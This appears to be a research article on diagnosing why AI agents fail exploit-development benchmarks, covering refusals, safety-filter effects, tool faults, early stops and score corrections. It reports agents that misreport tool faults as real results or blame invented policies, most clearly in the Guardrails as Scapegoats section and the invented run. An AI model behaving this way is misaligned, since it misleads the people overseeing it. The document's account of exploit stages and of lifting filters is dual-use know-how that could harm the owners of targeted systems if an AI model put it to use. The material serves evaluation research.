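The share of an agent's dismissals that are correct depends on the mix of targets as well as on how often it dismisses exploitable and unexploitable ones. A hypothetical agent dismisses 40% of exploitable targets and 90% of unexploitable ones. If 65 of 100 targets are exploitable, it wrongly dismisses 26 and correctly dismisses about 32, so only 55% of its dismissals are correct. If 20 of 100 are exploitable, the same dismissal rates make 90% of its dismissals correct.

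False dismissals can only be measured on targets with known exploits, such as the 239 tasks solved in ExploitGym's published runs. Opus 4.7 failed on 232 of these, and each failed run that ended in "not exploitable" was a false dismissal, but nobody has published how many there were. The rate on these tasks would probably understate the rate across all exploitable targets, since the ones no agent has solved are likely to be harder to recognise as exploitable.

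Measuring false alarms requires targets that are known to be safe, such as patched copies. ExploitBench includes fixed builds for every flaw, but it uses them to check whether an input triggers the flaw, not to test verdicts. Patched copies aren't always safe. In *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026), an agent produced some inputs that also crashed the patched program, because the patch was incomplete or the agent had hit another flaw. If one of those flaws were exploitable, an evaluator who treated every patched copy as safe would mark a correct "exploitable" verdict as a false alarm.

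Recent studies measure related verdicts, but none covers exactly this one. In *Patch2Vuln* (2026), an agent compared old and new versions of compiled programs to work out which flaw an update had fixed. It found the right place in 10 of 20 security updates and correctly reported no vulnerability in all five controls. But in two of the controls the programs were identical, and an agent with a true error rate as high as 45% could plausibly make no errors in five cases.

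*Prompting the Priorities* (2025) tested how urgently models would handle reported vulnerabilities. Every model overrated urgency more often than it underrated it, whereas Opus 4.7's transcripts show the opposite tendency. One possible reason is that calling a report urgent requires no further work, while an agent that calls an ExploitGym target exploitable still has to build the exploit. If so, error rates from triage tests won't carry over to exploitation benchmarks.

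A correct dismissal can also be a lucky guess, so the agent's reasons matter. *From SFT to RL* (2026) therefore grades the verdict, evidence and reasoning separately when a model examines patched code. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) gives an example of a well-founded dismissal. A model without tools reported that an attacker could tamper with a database query, but an agent with tools worked out that a condition in the code was always true, so the attacker's input never reached the query. Anyone can check that argument. A claim that a crash looks harmless is much weaker, as the V8 case shows.

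### No credit for being right

A pass-or-fail score gives zero to an agent that correctly calls a target unexploitable after ten minutes, to one that wrongly dismisses an exploitable target, and to one that works for two hours without success. Giving up can never raise the score, so this scoring rewards agents for trying everything until time runs out.

Someone paying for the work might prefer Opus 4.7, even though it scored lower than Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues estimate that Opus 4.7 cost $3.40 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $21.76. Dividing total spending by the number of successes gives about $440 per working exploit for Opus 4.7 and $1,300 for Opus 4.6. A security team sorting through hundreds of crash reports could reasonably choose Opus 4.7 if its false-dismissal rate were acceptable.

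Giving credit for correct dismissals would fix the incentive only if the benchmark also penalised false ones. Otherwise an agent could score well on a set with many impossible targets by dismissing everything. Until a benchmark has enough targets with known answers, it is safer to keep the exploit score as it is and report the verdicts beside it.

### Early stops and timeouts

An early stop and a timeout both count as failures, but a timeout shows only that the agent needed more than the two hours allowed or would never have succeeded. Statisticians call such an observation censored. GPT-5.5 timed out on 36% of the tasks and Claude Mythos Preview on 24%.

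Some of these unfinished runs could have succeeded. Together, the seven models solved 190 different tasks in their two-hour runs (calculated from the published overlaps). Adding the six-hour runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised the total to 239. The longer limit doesn't account for all of the extra 49, because the six-hour runs also gave those two models another attempt.

The usual statistical corrections for censoring assume that the cutoff is unrelated to the agent's chance of success. This is roughly true of a fixed time limit but false for an early stop, because the agent chooses when to quit and may quit when it is making no progress. Treating an early stop as a run that needed more time would therefore tend to overstate the agent's ability.

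Run lengths help separate the two. Opus 4.7's runs averaged 14.4 minutes, so at most 12% of them reached two hours. The runs that neither succeeded nor timed out averaged about 39 minutes for GPT-5.5 and 109 minutes for Mythos Preview, assuming each timeout lasted exactly two hours. GPT-5.5 therefore often stopped with most of its time left, while Mythos Preview usually worked almost to the limit. Some of these runs had captured a flag through another flaw, and others may have crashed, so identifying the early stops still requires reading the transcripts.

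Call counts add information that time alone doesn't provide, since a slow model service can use up two hours with little work done. Lee and Brumley therefore prefer to limit turns, and point to the roughly eightfold difference in calls between models in ExploitGym. But the models' speeds ranged only from 2.1 calls per minute for GLM-5.1 to 5.4 for GPT-5.5, a factor of about 2.6. Most of the eightfold difference comes from Opus 4.7 quitting early, which a turn limit would not prevent. A turn limit would also disadvantage a model that works in small steps, as Ziegler found with Opus 4.7.

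## Failures to build a working exploit

People who design exploitation benchmarks mainly want to measure exploit-construction failures. These can happen early or late, because building an exploit has roughly five stages:

1. Understanding the flaw. The agent works out what is wrong in the program and what an attacker could gain from it.
2. Reaching the flaw. An input makes the program run the faulty code.
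3. Triggering the flaw. The faulty code does something it shouldn't, such as crash the program.
4. Gaining a limited capability. The agent turns the misbehavior into something it controls, such as reading a piece of memory that should be off limits.
5. Reaching the required outcome. In ExploitGym, this means running code without authorisation.

The materials an agent starts with determine which stages a benchmark tests. ExploitGym gives agents an input that triggers the flaw, so they don't have to find one. ExploitBench provides the patch but no such input. Under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that never understood the flaw gets the same zero as one that was a single step from running code.

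### Sixteen milestones on 41 browser flaws

Lee and Brumley group ExploitBench's 16 scored steps, or milestones, into five tiers, from 5 (the easiest) to 1. The table shows results for four of the models, run without reminders to continue. It lists how many of the 41 V8 flaws each model took to each tier in the best of three runs.

| Tier | What the agent has shown | Milestones | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
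|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | It can run the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| 4 | It can trigger the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 24 | 5 |
| 3 | It has limited control inside V8's sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | It can read or change memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | It controls what the program runs | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 would all score zero on a pass-or-fail test, because none of them achieved arbitrary code execution in these runs. GPT-5.5's single Tier 1 result was for reaching the milestone just before arbitrary code execution.

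The two Claude models with no Tier 1 results got stuck at different points. Haiku 4.5 rarely got past running the faulty code, while Opus 4.7 triggered more than half of the flaws and gained limited control from 12. Haiku's runs cost less than a dollar on average. When the harness reminded it to continue, its average cost more than tripled but it triggered only one more flaw, which suggests that quitting early explains little of its poor result.

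A program does all the grading. For the lower tiers, it runs each submission on the vulnerable and patched builds and compares the results. For the higher ones, it sets a random challenge, such as reporting a secret number stored in memory that the agent shouldn't be able to read. The agent must pass three rounds, and the program changes the memory layout before each one. Lee and Brumley later found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, none of which earned credit.

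Reaching Tier 5 is weak evidence of skill because the patch shows which lines are faulty, and many patches also include a test that demonstrates a basic effect of the flaw. Lee and Brumley therefore base their main conclusions on the tiers above triggering.

Escaping the sandbox, which takes an agent from Tier 3 to Tier 2, was the main barrier for the stronger models. Mythos Preview escaped on 21 of the 35 flaws where it reached Tier 3 (60%), far more often than GPT-5.5 (2 of 13), but the sandbox still stopped it more often than any other step did. Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview met no such barrier, but they base this on the 21 flaws where it had already escaped.

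Some of those stops may be due to the 300-turn limit. Mythos Preview's escapes took 206 turns on average, so a slightly slower run could have reached the limit first.

### The first ExploitBench scores

The public leaderboard also combines the milestones into one number, which is the average share of milestones that an agent reaches across its runs, according to Epoch AI, which republishes the results. The first published scores were 9.90 of 16 for Mythos Preview and 5.51 for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. Newer models have scored higher. In June 2026, LLM Stats listed a self-reported score of 78% for Claude Fable 5, or about 12.5 of 16 if the measure is the same.

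The early scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 probably come from different harnesses. Mythos Preview got 9.90 with reminders and 9.55 without them. The harness sends these reminders automatically, although The Decoder calls them human hints. GPT-5.5's 5.51 appears to come from OpenAI's own coding harness. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 fully exploited two flaws in reaching that score. Cheng and colleagues write that the only model besides Mythos Preview to achieve this needed a proprietary harness.

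An average score also doesn't show where an agent stops. An agent that reaches eight milestones on every flaw averages 8, and so does one that reaches all sixteen on half the flaws and none on the rest. Only the second agent completes any attacks. Readers need the counts for each tier to tell the two agents apart.

### Kernel flaws

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the step from triggering a flaw to gaining a limited capability. Its benchmark, KEX-bench, has 45 tasks, 25 on Linux and 20 on Windows, based on 40 known flaws. Each task asks for one specific capability, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen place in kernel memory. An automatic check tests for exactly that effect, so a crash alone scores nothing.

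The researchers tested eleven pairings of a coding agent with a model. Each pairing attempted every task once with only a description of the flaw and its patch, and once with a working example that triggered the flaw as well. Without the example, 37 of 495 runs succeeded. Jang and colleagues sorted the other 458 into three failure modes (the totals below add up their published counts):

| Failure mode | What happened | All failures (458) | Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Linux (11) |
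|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect exploit logic | The code ran but never demonstrably reached the flaw | 374 (82%) | 4 |
| Crash without the capability | The agent caused a crash or similar fault but did not gain the required capability | 84 (18%) | 7 |
| Early termination | The agent stopped with budget left and the goal unmet | 356 (78%) | 2 |

The counts add up to more than the number of failures because early termination overlaps with the other two modes. For example, an agent can crash the kernel and then give up. Incorrect logic and crashes together account for all 458 failures, so early termination seems never to be a failure's only label.

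The name "incorrect exploit logic" is slightly misleading. These agents failed to reach the flaw, or at least to show that they had reached it, so it is unknown whether they could have exploited it.

Weak agents strongly affect the overall percentages, because the five of eleven pairings that solved nothing without the example contributed 225 of the 458 failures. The strongest pairing, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, tended to fail at different stages on Linux and Windows. It solved 14 of the 25 Linux tasks and caused a crash or similar fault in most of its Linux failures. On Windows, where agents had no source code, it solved only one task and failed to produce a confirmed crash in 14 of its 19 failures.

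Giving agents the triggering example shows more directly where they get stuck. With it, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code solved 23 Linux tasks instead of 14, and 8 Windows tasks instead of 1. Across all pairings, successes rose from 37 to 113. Many of the original failures seem to have come from the earlier stages, although some of the difference could be chance. The remaining 382 runs failed even with the trigger.

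To measure how much results vary between runs, Jang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness five more times on every task, with the triggering example. On Linux it solved about 10 of 25 tasks per run, but it solved 21 at least once, so about 73% of its failures were on tasks that it solved in another run. On Windows it solved about 5 of 20 per run and only 7 at least once, so about 86% of its failures were on tasks that it never solved. The Linux failures were mostly due to inconsistent performance, but on Windows the model seems to lack the ability to solve most of the tasks, or at least to solve them within five attempts.

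### Recent contest challenges

*Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a 2026 conference poster by Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama, shows more precisely where agents get stuck. It tested two agents on 28 challenges from hacking contests held between September 2025 and March 2026. The contests took place after both models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the solutions. Contest organisers normally design challenges to be solvable, so impossible targets are unlikely to explain the failures.

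Each agent had up to three attempts of one hour per challenge. Two experienced exploit developers then read the logs of the failed runs and recorded the last stage the agent completed.

| Stage reached at least once | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex CLI with GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the vulnerability | 27 | 26 |
| Confirmed it with a triggering input | 26 | 26 |
| Learned the randomised memory addresses | 15 | 18 |
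| Gained a limited capability | 12 | 19 |
| Solved the challenge | 11 (39%) | 16 (57%) |

Most failures occurred when the agent had to learn the memory addresses that a standard defence randomises. In 19 of the 29 failures, counting each agent and challenge separately, the agent had confirmed the flaw but never learned the addresses. ExploitGym's main runs had such defences turned off, so this step is probably a smaller obstacle there.

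Agents don't always complete the stages in order. Codex CLI gained a limited capability on 19 challenges but found the memory addresses on only 18. In one case, it gained some control over the program but couldn't use it without the addresses. Fujiwara and colleagues identify skipped stages as one of two common causes of failure. In the other, triggering the flaw silently damaged the program's memory, and the agent kept retrying later steps without identifying why they failed.

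When the researchers doubled the time limit for the unsolved challenges, Claude Code's solved total rose from 11 to 16 and Codex CLI's from 16 to 23, eliminating 12 of their 29 combined failures. The agents also got another attempt, so the experiment doesn't show whether those 12 failures were due to too little time or bad luck.

Fujiwara and colleagues also gave the agents logs of their own failed attempts at eight of the hardest challenges. The success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%, which suggests that the agents often had the necessary skills but had chosen a bad plan.

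### Web flaws and an older model

An agent attacking a website can fail before it works out what the vulnerability allows. *AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of agents built around GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 40 critical flaws in web applications. The team received the source code and the general type and location of each flaw. It exploited 12 of the 40 within five runs.

The researchers examined 25 of the 28 failures by hand and could assign several causes to each:

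| Cause | Failures (of 25) | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the vulnerability | 15 (60%) | Wrong assumptions about who has access (6) |
| Attacked the wrong part of the application | 11 (44%) | Wrong entry point (10) |
| Missed a precondition | 11 (44%) | Ignored a login or role requirement (5) |
| Built a wrong payload or request | 6 (24%) | Wrong values (4) |
| Used its attempts badly | 5 (20%) | Repeated actions that had already failed (4) |

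In four of the misreadings, the agents were misled by the official category they had been given for the flaw, which could suggest, for instance, that an attacker could only read files when the flaw also allowed creating or deleting them. In three others, the agents assumed defences that did not exist. In two cases, they wrongly dismissed a flaw as unexploitable, and some ExploitGym agents may have made the same mistake when they stopped early.

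Sajadi and colleagues left out three other failures because they didn't suit the setting. One flaw was in a component whose source code was unavailable, one application was closed source, and one flaw couldn't practically be exploited from a command line. The last is a limit of the harness, much like the missing browser in Bouchari and colleagues' tests. If none of the three involved a payload or request error, including them would lower the share of failures with such an error from 24% to 21%.

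### Writing the payload may be a minority of the problem

In 19 of AXE's 25 analysed failures, the researchers found no error in the payload (the data or code that an attack delivers to its target) or in the request that carried it. More often, the agents had misunderstood the flaw, attacked the wrong place or neglected a condition that the attack needed. Similarly, in the kernel study, 82% of failures came before the agent had demonstrably reached the flaw. Payload errors may therefore account for only a minority of failures, even after an evaluator excludes refusals, broken tools and impossible targets.

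AXE's 24% may understate how often agents would get the payload wrong. An agent that attacks the wrong page may never reach the point where its payload matters, so its payload errors can go uncounted. AXE's agents could also use an existing program that writes attack inputs for database flaws, which Sajadi and colleagues say substantially reduced payload errors.

Newer models probably also fail later in the exploitation process. Most of the failed agents in Koyalwar's audit had attacked the right flaw, and in the contest challenges the agents nearly always identified it. GPT-4o's misreadings are therefore a poor guide to how current agents fail. But agents that understand the flaw may still fail before they get to the final payload. In the contest challenges, they most often got stuck trying to obtain a piece of information that they needed first.

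Why an agent fails affects which improvements would raise its benchmark score. Writing better payloads helps little on tasks where the agent attacks the wrong entry point. Help with planning or reading source code could raise its score more, although failures with several causes may need several fixes.

### What a low tier can hide

Milestones record how far an agent got, but it may have stopped for reasons unrelated to its skill. An agent that triggers a flaw and then declines to develop it further gets the same tier as one that tries everything it can think of without getting further. Lee and Brumley check transcripts for standard refusals only after the runs end, and the check doesn't change the scores.

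Jang and colleagues list three failure modes, and refusal isn't one of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code stopped early on all 45 tasks when it had no triggering example, but the counts don't show whether it gave up or refused.

Service failures can also lower the tier an agent reaches. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the faulty code on only 29 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws when it was given reminders to continue, compared with 40 without them. Service failures cut short its runs with reminders, which probably helps explain the difference, since the reminders themselves are unlikely to have made the model worse at such an easy task.

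The harness can change how far the same model gets even when nothing is broken. GPT-5.5 reached Tier 3 on 13 flaws in ExploitBench's standard harness and on 20 in OpenAI's harness, at about a fifth of the cost per run. In the kernel study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the triggering example in both harnesses, and it solved 19 of the 25 Linux tasks in Claude Code but only 10 in OpenCode. On the ten tasks that only the Claude Code version solved, the OpenCode version ran more than three times as many attempts but submitted a result to the final check on only five tasks, so its low score partly reflects work it never submitted.

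Automatic grading can also miss progress. Some V8 flaws make the engine produce incorrect machine code without an immediate memory error. ExploitBench's checks for triggering often fail to detect these flaws, so an agent could trigger one and get no credit for Tier 4. An exploit that works only some of the time also gets no credit if it fails any of the three rounds. Lee and Brumley chose this rule deliberately, but an attacker with unlimited tries might be satisfied with an unreliable exploit.

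Finally, some flaws may not allow a full exploit. If a flaw allows limited control inside the sandbox but no escape, even a perfect agent would stop at Tier 3. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview fully exploited 21 of the 41 flaws across the versions with and without reminders, so an unexploitable target can't explain a weaker agent's low tier on those 21. On the other 20, an agent that stopped at Tier 3 may already have achieved everything the flaw allows.

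## Finding the cause of a failed run

An evaluator can use five checks to narrow down why an agent failed.

### Five checks

1. Check the environment. Run the reference solution or, if the task has none, the proof-of-vulnerability input and a health check.
2. Check the provider's records for filter labels, error codes and replies that came from a different model than the one under test.
3. Read the transcript, including the tool calls, for refusals, tool errors and early stops. Note where each one occurs.
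4. Look for independent proof that the target is exploitable in this configuration, such as a working exploit or another agent's success through the intended flaw.
5. Record an exploit-construction failure only if the target is exploitable and nothing in the earlier checks could explain the result. An agent that simply gave up gets this label and an early-stop label.

These checks start with the environment because a fault there can affect everything that follows, whereas the formula for the success rate starts with whether the agent attempted the task. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at AISI, METR and five other organisations, also advises dealing with environment problems first. A run can have several problems, so the evaluator should complete all the checks even after finding one.

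If the evidence doesn't show why a run failed, the evaluator should record the cause as undetermined and list the causes that are still possible. This will happen often in ExploitGym. Most of the targets that the published runs failed to exploit came without a working exploit, so even a perfect reading of the transcript could leave the fourth check unresolved. Similarly, when the AXE agents built by Sajadi and colleagues fail to exploit a reported flaw, the researchers leave the report for a person to review rather than treat it as disproved.

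### What AISI found in its transcripts

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* shows how much information a score can leave out. AISI ran each of nine models ten times on each of 71 private hacking challenges and examined the 6,390 transcripts. The models date from February 2024 to May 2025, and AISI identifies them by code instead of name.

One model, B4, refused in at least 30% of its attempts. It usually submitted its apology through the flag submission tool, and the harness answered each wrong flag with another prompt, so these runs went on for about 800 messages. An evaluator who judged effort by run length would have thought B4 was persistent. Kassianik and colleagues' refusal detector only counts messages without a tool call, so it would have missed most of these refusals.

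For another model, B5, a keyword search found usage-policy warnings in 31% of transcripts. AISI also had GPT-4.1 check individual messages for refusals and similar statements, but it flagged almost nothing in B5's. The two methods used different measures, and GPT-4.1 checked only some of the tasks. More than three-quarters of B5's messages also had no commentary, which left GPT-4.1 little to judge. A provider's filter records don't have this weakness, because they don't depend on what the model writes.

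GPT-4.1 was more reliable on single messages than on whole transcripts. Checking 90 failed runs this way cost about £300, so checking all 6,390 would have cost about £21,000.

AISI has since made this kind of review easier to repeat. Together with Meridian Labs, AISI built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for searching transcripts and running scanners, which are automatic checks for a particular pattern. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate it on Cybench runs with unexpectedly low scores. A keyword search missed some of the refusals, so they had a model read each transcript and choose one of four grades:

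- No refusal: the agent earnestly tries to solve the task.
- Partial refusal: it shows some refusal but makes meaningful progress.
- Indirect refusal: it avoids the task without openly refusing.
- Critical refusal: it keeps refusing and never attempts the task.

The third grade could help with agents that stop early out of unstated reluctance, although a scanner would still have to distinguish reluctance from a lack of ideas. Dubois and colleagues used whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. The earlier AISI study checked messages one at a time for better accuracy, so evaluators may want to check both whole transcripts and individual messages.

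Scanners can also make mistakes. Some have started solving the challenge instead of grading the transcript, and some have reported content that isn't there. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the scanner cite the relevant passage and comparing its results with human labels. The comparison should include runs the scanner didn't flag, because any cases it missed will be among them. Evaluators should repeat the comparison whenever they change the model behind the scanner.

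They remove empty and incomplete runs before the analysis. This is risky when the aim is to explain failures, because a filter or a service fault may have cut those runs short.

AISI's newest tool is Transect, from October 2026. AISI describes it as a way to follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate closely and check an interpretation against the transcript.

### Agents that misreport a fault

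Agents often explain why they stopped, but the explanation may be wrong. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, July 2026) tested how agents respond when a tool fails but reports success. It used 30 harmless requests and 12 mock business tools, including ones for account balances and medical records. Every tool returned an empty list, an empty field, an unknown error code or a fragment of a record. No instruction or tool description restricted access to any data.

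Singh tested every combination of request and fault on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models, for a total of 480 runs. Of these, 84 ended in errors, mostly because a Llama model kept retrying. The agents acknowledged a technical failure in 43.2% of the other 396 runs. In 56.6%, they treated the fault as a real result, for instance by reporting that a user had no profile data. An agent blamed a policy in only one run (0.25%).

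Singh then added a sentence to the instructions telling the agents to protect privacy and not to share restricted information. Policy explanations rose to 15 of 380 runs (3.95%), and nine of the 15 involved medical records. Some of these might be sincere caution, since a model could reasonably treat a medical record as confidential. But in each case the tool had returned no usable data, so the policy was not the reason the request failed.

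The models are old and each agent made only a simple lookup, so the rates probably don't apply to exploitation benchmarks. The difference between admitting a failure and inventing a result is also small. Singh counts "unable to retrieve the profile" as an admission and "no profile data available" as an invention.

In exploitation, mistaking a fault for a result could matter more than inventing a policy. An agent whose debugger returns nothing might conclude that the program's memory is undamaged and call the target unexploitable. Sajadi and colleagues describe a similar mistake in one of AXE's runs. The agent sent malformed requests, received no confirmation that they had worked, and took that as a sign of a defence. It then repeated the same requests.

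An evaluator can catch some of these cases by comparing the agent's explanation with the tool output that preceded it. Singh suggests automating this by flagging runs in which a tool returns an empty or malformed response and the agent's answer contains policy wording. With the neutral instructions, this check raised no false alarms, but it missed the only real case because the agent said the task exceeded the limits of its functions rather than using policy wording.

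### Several causes in one run

Sajadi and colleagues' analysis of AXE is a good model for labelling failures by hand. Two of them read each failed run and decided which component went wrong first: the planner, the agent that reads source code or the agent that carries out the attack. They then described the errors in that component's part of the transcript without a fixed list of categories, a method called open coding. They grouped the descriptions into categories, gave each run as many labels as it needed and discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

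The 25 runs received 48 labels, almost two each. In one run, the planner chose the wrong entry point and also overlooked a configuration change that the attack required. Fixing only one of these mistakes would probably not have been enough for the attack to succeed.

The consensus doesn't show how often the two readers agreed before they talked. Because they blamed the planner in 19 of the 25 runs, they may also not have counted any faulty requests the attacking agent sent later in those runs. This is another reason AXE's low share of payload errors may be an underestimate.

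Labeling a failed run by the first thing that went wrong can also mislead, because that problem may not have affected the outcome. An agent might mistype a command in the third minute, correct it in the fourth and fail an hour later for an unrelated reason. A summary table may need to list each run only once, but the full record should include every problem, the evidence for it and whether the agent recovered.

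### How well models judge transcripts

Few teams can read thousands of transcripts, so they use models as judges. The judges' accuracy depends heavily on the question.

ExploitGym's judges only had to determine whether a successful exploit used the intended vulnerability. The human audit covered 58 successful runs, 30 that used it and 28 that did not, and excluded one more that neither reviewer could decide. The GPT-5.5 judge made no mistakes and the Claude Opus 4.6 judge made two, but even zero mistakes in 58 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%.

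The audit probably didn't reveal every kind of error. Both of the Opus judge's mistakes in the audit came from being too lenient. But Wang and colleagues report that when the two judges disagreed in the main results, each was the stricter one about equally often. When the Opus judge was stricter, either it had rejected a valid exploit or the GPT-5.5 judge had accepted an invalid one, and neither mistake occurred in the audit.

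The audit also included no failed runs, so it did not measure how well a model can identify the cause of a failure. Unlike a successful run, a failed run has no working exploit for the judge to examine, so the judge has to work out what was missing.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this harder task in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems that answer questions requiring research. The best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time, but the exact step only 14.2% of the time. For the one hand-designed system, the best result for the exact step was 8.77%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

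The task was hard for people too. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

These results come from models such as GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, and current models probably do better. The questions in newer datasets are also more realistic. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, distinguishes failures with a single error, failures in which an error spreads through later steps, and failures with several causes. One dataset it lists, MP-Bench, marks several steps in a failure instead of one. Until someone tests current models on failed exploitation runs, it seems safest to use them to find passages for a person to read, rather than to assign the cause on their own.

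Who&When also has a problem with its labels. Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run after someone replaces one mistaken action with a correct one. The error is decisive if:

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several errors meet this condition, only the earliest counts. The experts applied the definition by reading transcripts, without replacing the action and rerunning the system, so their labels are educated guesses about what would have happened. The definition also requires correcting every action after the replaced one. Taken literally, this could make a harmless early slip decisive, because the corrected run no longer contains the later mistake that caused the failure.

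### Running the task again with one change

A transcript shows only what happened in one run. To say that something caused the failure, an evaluator also has to know what would have happened without it. For example, AISI found refusals and tool problems in its study, but couldn't tell whether the models would have solved more tasks without them.

Rerunning the task with one thing changed can answer the question:

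| Suspected cause | Change | If the agent succeeds more often | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Lift it through trusted access | The filter prevented some successes | Something else also prevents success, perhaps a trained refusal |
| Broken or missing tool | Repair or add it | The tool problem prevented some successes | The agent faces another obstacle |
| Early stop | Prompt the agent to continue | Some runs ended too soon | More time alone doesn't help |
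| Impossible target | Use a similar target with a known exploit | The original may be impossible, or only harder | The agent probably can't exploit this kind of target |

The last change is the least precise, because a new target differs from the old one in more than whether it is exploitable.

A problem found in a failed run may not be what caused the failure. In ExploitGym's filter experiment, GPT-5.5 never succeeded with the filters on, but with them off it still failed on 778 of the 898 tasks. So on most tasks the filter stopped an agent that would probably have failed anyway, and no one could have identified those tasks from the filtered transcripts alone.

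Docent, a transcript-analysis tool from Transluce, can find packages that an agent tried to use but the environment lacked. The evaluator can then simply install them and rerun the task.

One rerun is not enough to show that a repair worked, because a failed task can succeed on another attempt without any repair. This often happened with GPT-5.4 on the Linux tasks in Jang and colleagues' kernel study. An evaluator who reruns only the failed tasks, and only with the repair, will therefore almost always see an improvement.

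A fair test of a change compares several runs with it to several runs without it. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 runs with a repaired debugger and in 2 of 10 with the broken one. If the repair had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 17% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. With the same success rates over twice as many runs (12 of 20 and 4 of 20), that probability falls to about 2%.

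Evaluators can also make the same change once on each of many tasks, as Wang and colleagues did with the filter. This shows the change's effect on the benchmark as a whole but leaves some doubt about each task.

A broken part may have contributed to a failure even if repairing it makes no difference. If the debugger is broken and the agent has also misunderstood the flaw, the run may still fail when only one of these problems is fixed. To detect this, the evaluator has to test four versions: the original, one with the debugger repaired, one with the flaw explained, and one with both changes.

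### An invented run

Suppose an agent has two hours to exploit a flaw in an image library, but stops after 41 minutes without the flag.

The task has no reference solution. The proof-of-vulnerability input still triggers the flaw, and the flag is in place. The debugger works when the evaluator tries it after the run, but nobody tested it beforehand. The provider's records show no filter events, and every reply came from the right model.

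According to the transcript, the debugger returned no output at minute 12. The agent repeated the command twice, got nothing, and went on without it. At minute 38 it wrote that a security policy prevented it from inspecting the program, although its instructions contain no such policy. At minute 41 it called the target unexploitable and stopped. That was wrong, because another model has exploited the same target through the intended flaw in the same configuration.

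The evaluator would record:

| Possible cause | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Ruled out | No filter events, and the right model throughout |
| Impossible target | Ruled out | Another model's exploit |
| Early stop | Confirmed | 79 minutes left |
| Environment fault | Possible | Empty debugger output, and no test before the run |
| Tool misuse | Possible | The same command three times |
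| Refusal | Possible | The agent mentioned a policy, but only after the debugger failed |
| Exploit-construction failure | Possible | The agent wrongly dismissed an exploitable target |

The main cause is undetermined. A reviewer would blame the debugger if they looked for the first problem, record a refusal if they believed the agent's explanation, and conclude that the agent had misjudged the flaw if they read only the last message.

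The evaluator can start by repeating the agent's exact debugger command in a working copy of the environment. If the command returns nothing there either, it was probably wrong, which suggests the agent misused the tool. If it returns useful output, the original debugger was probably broken.

Rerunning the agent from the saved state at minute 12 should settle the main cause. The agent gets the correct debugger output in ten runs and nothing, as before, in ten others. If it succeeds in seven of the first ten and one of the second ten, the missing output was a cause of the failure. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. If the agent still cites a policy and stops with the correct output, the evaluator should record a refusal. If it keeps working in both groups, without refusing or meeting another tool problem, and still never succeeds, the evaluator can record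 an exploit-construction failure.

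## Correcting and comparing benchmark scores

An evaluator who has counted how many runs failed for each reason can use the counts to correct the score. Each correction method relies on an assumption about runs that a refusal or fault cut short. The best method depends on what the evaluator wants the score to measure.

### Four ways to calculate a score

Suppose an agent gets one attempt at each of N tasks. It succeeds on k and refuses R. Of the N tasks, S are solvable, meaning somebody could exploit the target under the benchmark's rules.

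| Score | Formula | Assumption when used to measure ability |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | k / N | The agent would have failed every task it refused |
| Rate without refusals | k / (N − R) | The refused tasks are no harder than the rest, and no easier |
| Bounds | k / N to (k + R) / N | Nothing about the refused tasks, but the refusal count must be complete |
| Rate on solvable tasks | k / S | The solvable count is right, and every success was on a solvable task |

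The first three rows come from one formula. If q is the success rate that the agent would have had on the refused tasks, its score with no refusals would be:

(k + qR) / N

Setting q to 0 gives the raw rate, and setting it to 1 gives the upper bound. If q equals the success rate on the attempted tasks, the formula simplifies to k / (N − R).

That last value of q is convenient but hard to justify, because refused tasks are unlikely to be a random sample and may be harder than the rest.

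An evaluator can estimate q by running the model again after the refusals stop. In the Cybench runs by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 11 of 117 and refused the other 106. After the account passed verification, the model solved about 102. If nothing else had changed, q would be 91 of 106, or 86%, whereas Sol's success rate on the runs it did not refuse, 11 of 11, implies 100%. But the same calculation for GPT-5.6 Luna gives a negative success rate, so Sol's 86% is only a rough figure.

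The bounds always differ by R / N, the refusal rate. For Sol's first Cybench run, the bounds are 9.4% and 100%, so the run provides almost no information about the model's ability.

### Corrected ExploitGym scores

The table applies these formulas to four of the models that Wang and colleagues tested on ExploitGym's 898 tasks. It uses two figures for how many tasks are solvable: the 700 that OpenAI's models solved at least once, and the benchmark authors' estimate of 60–70%.

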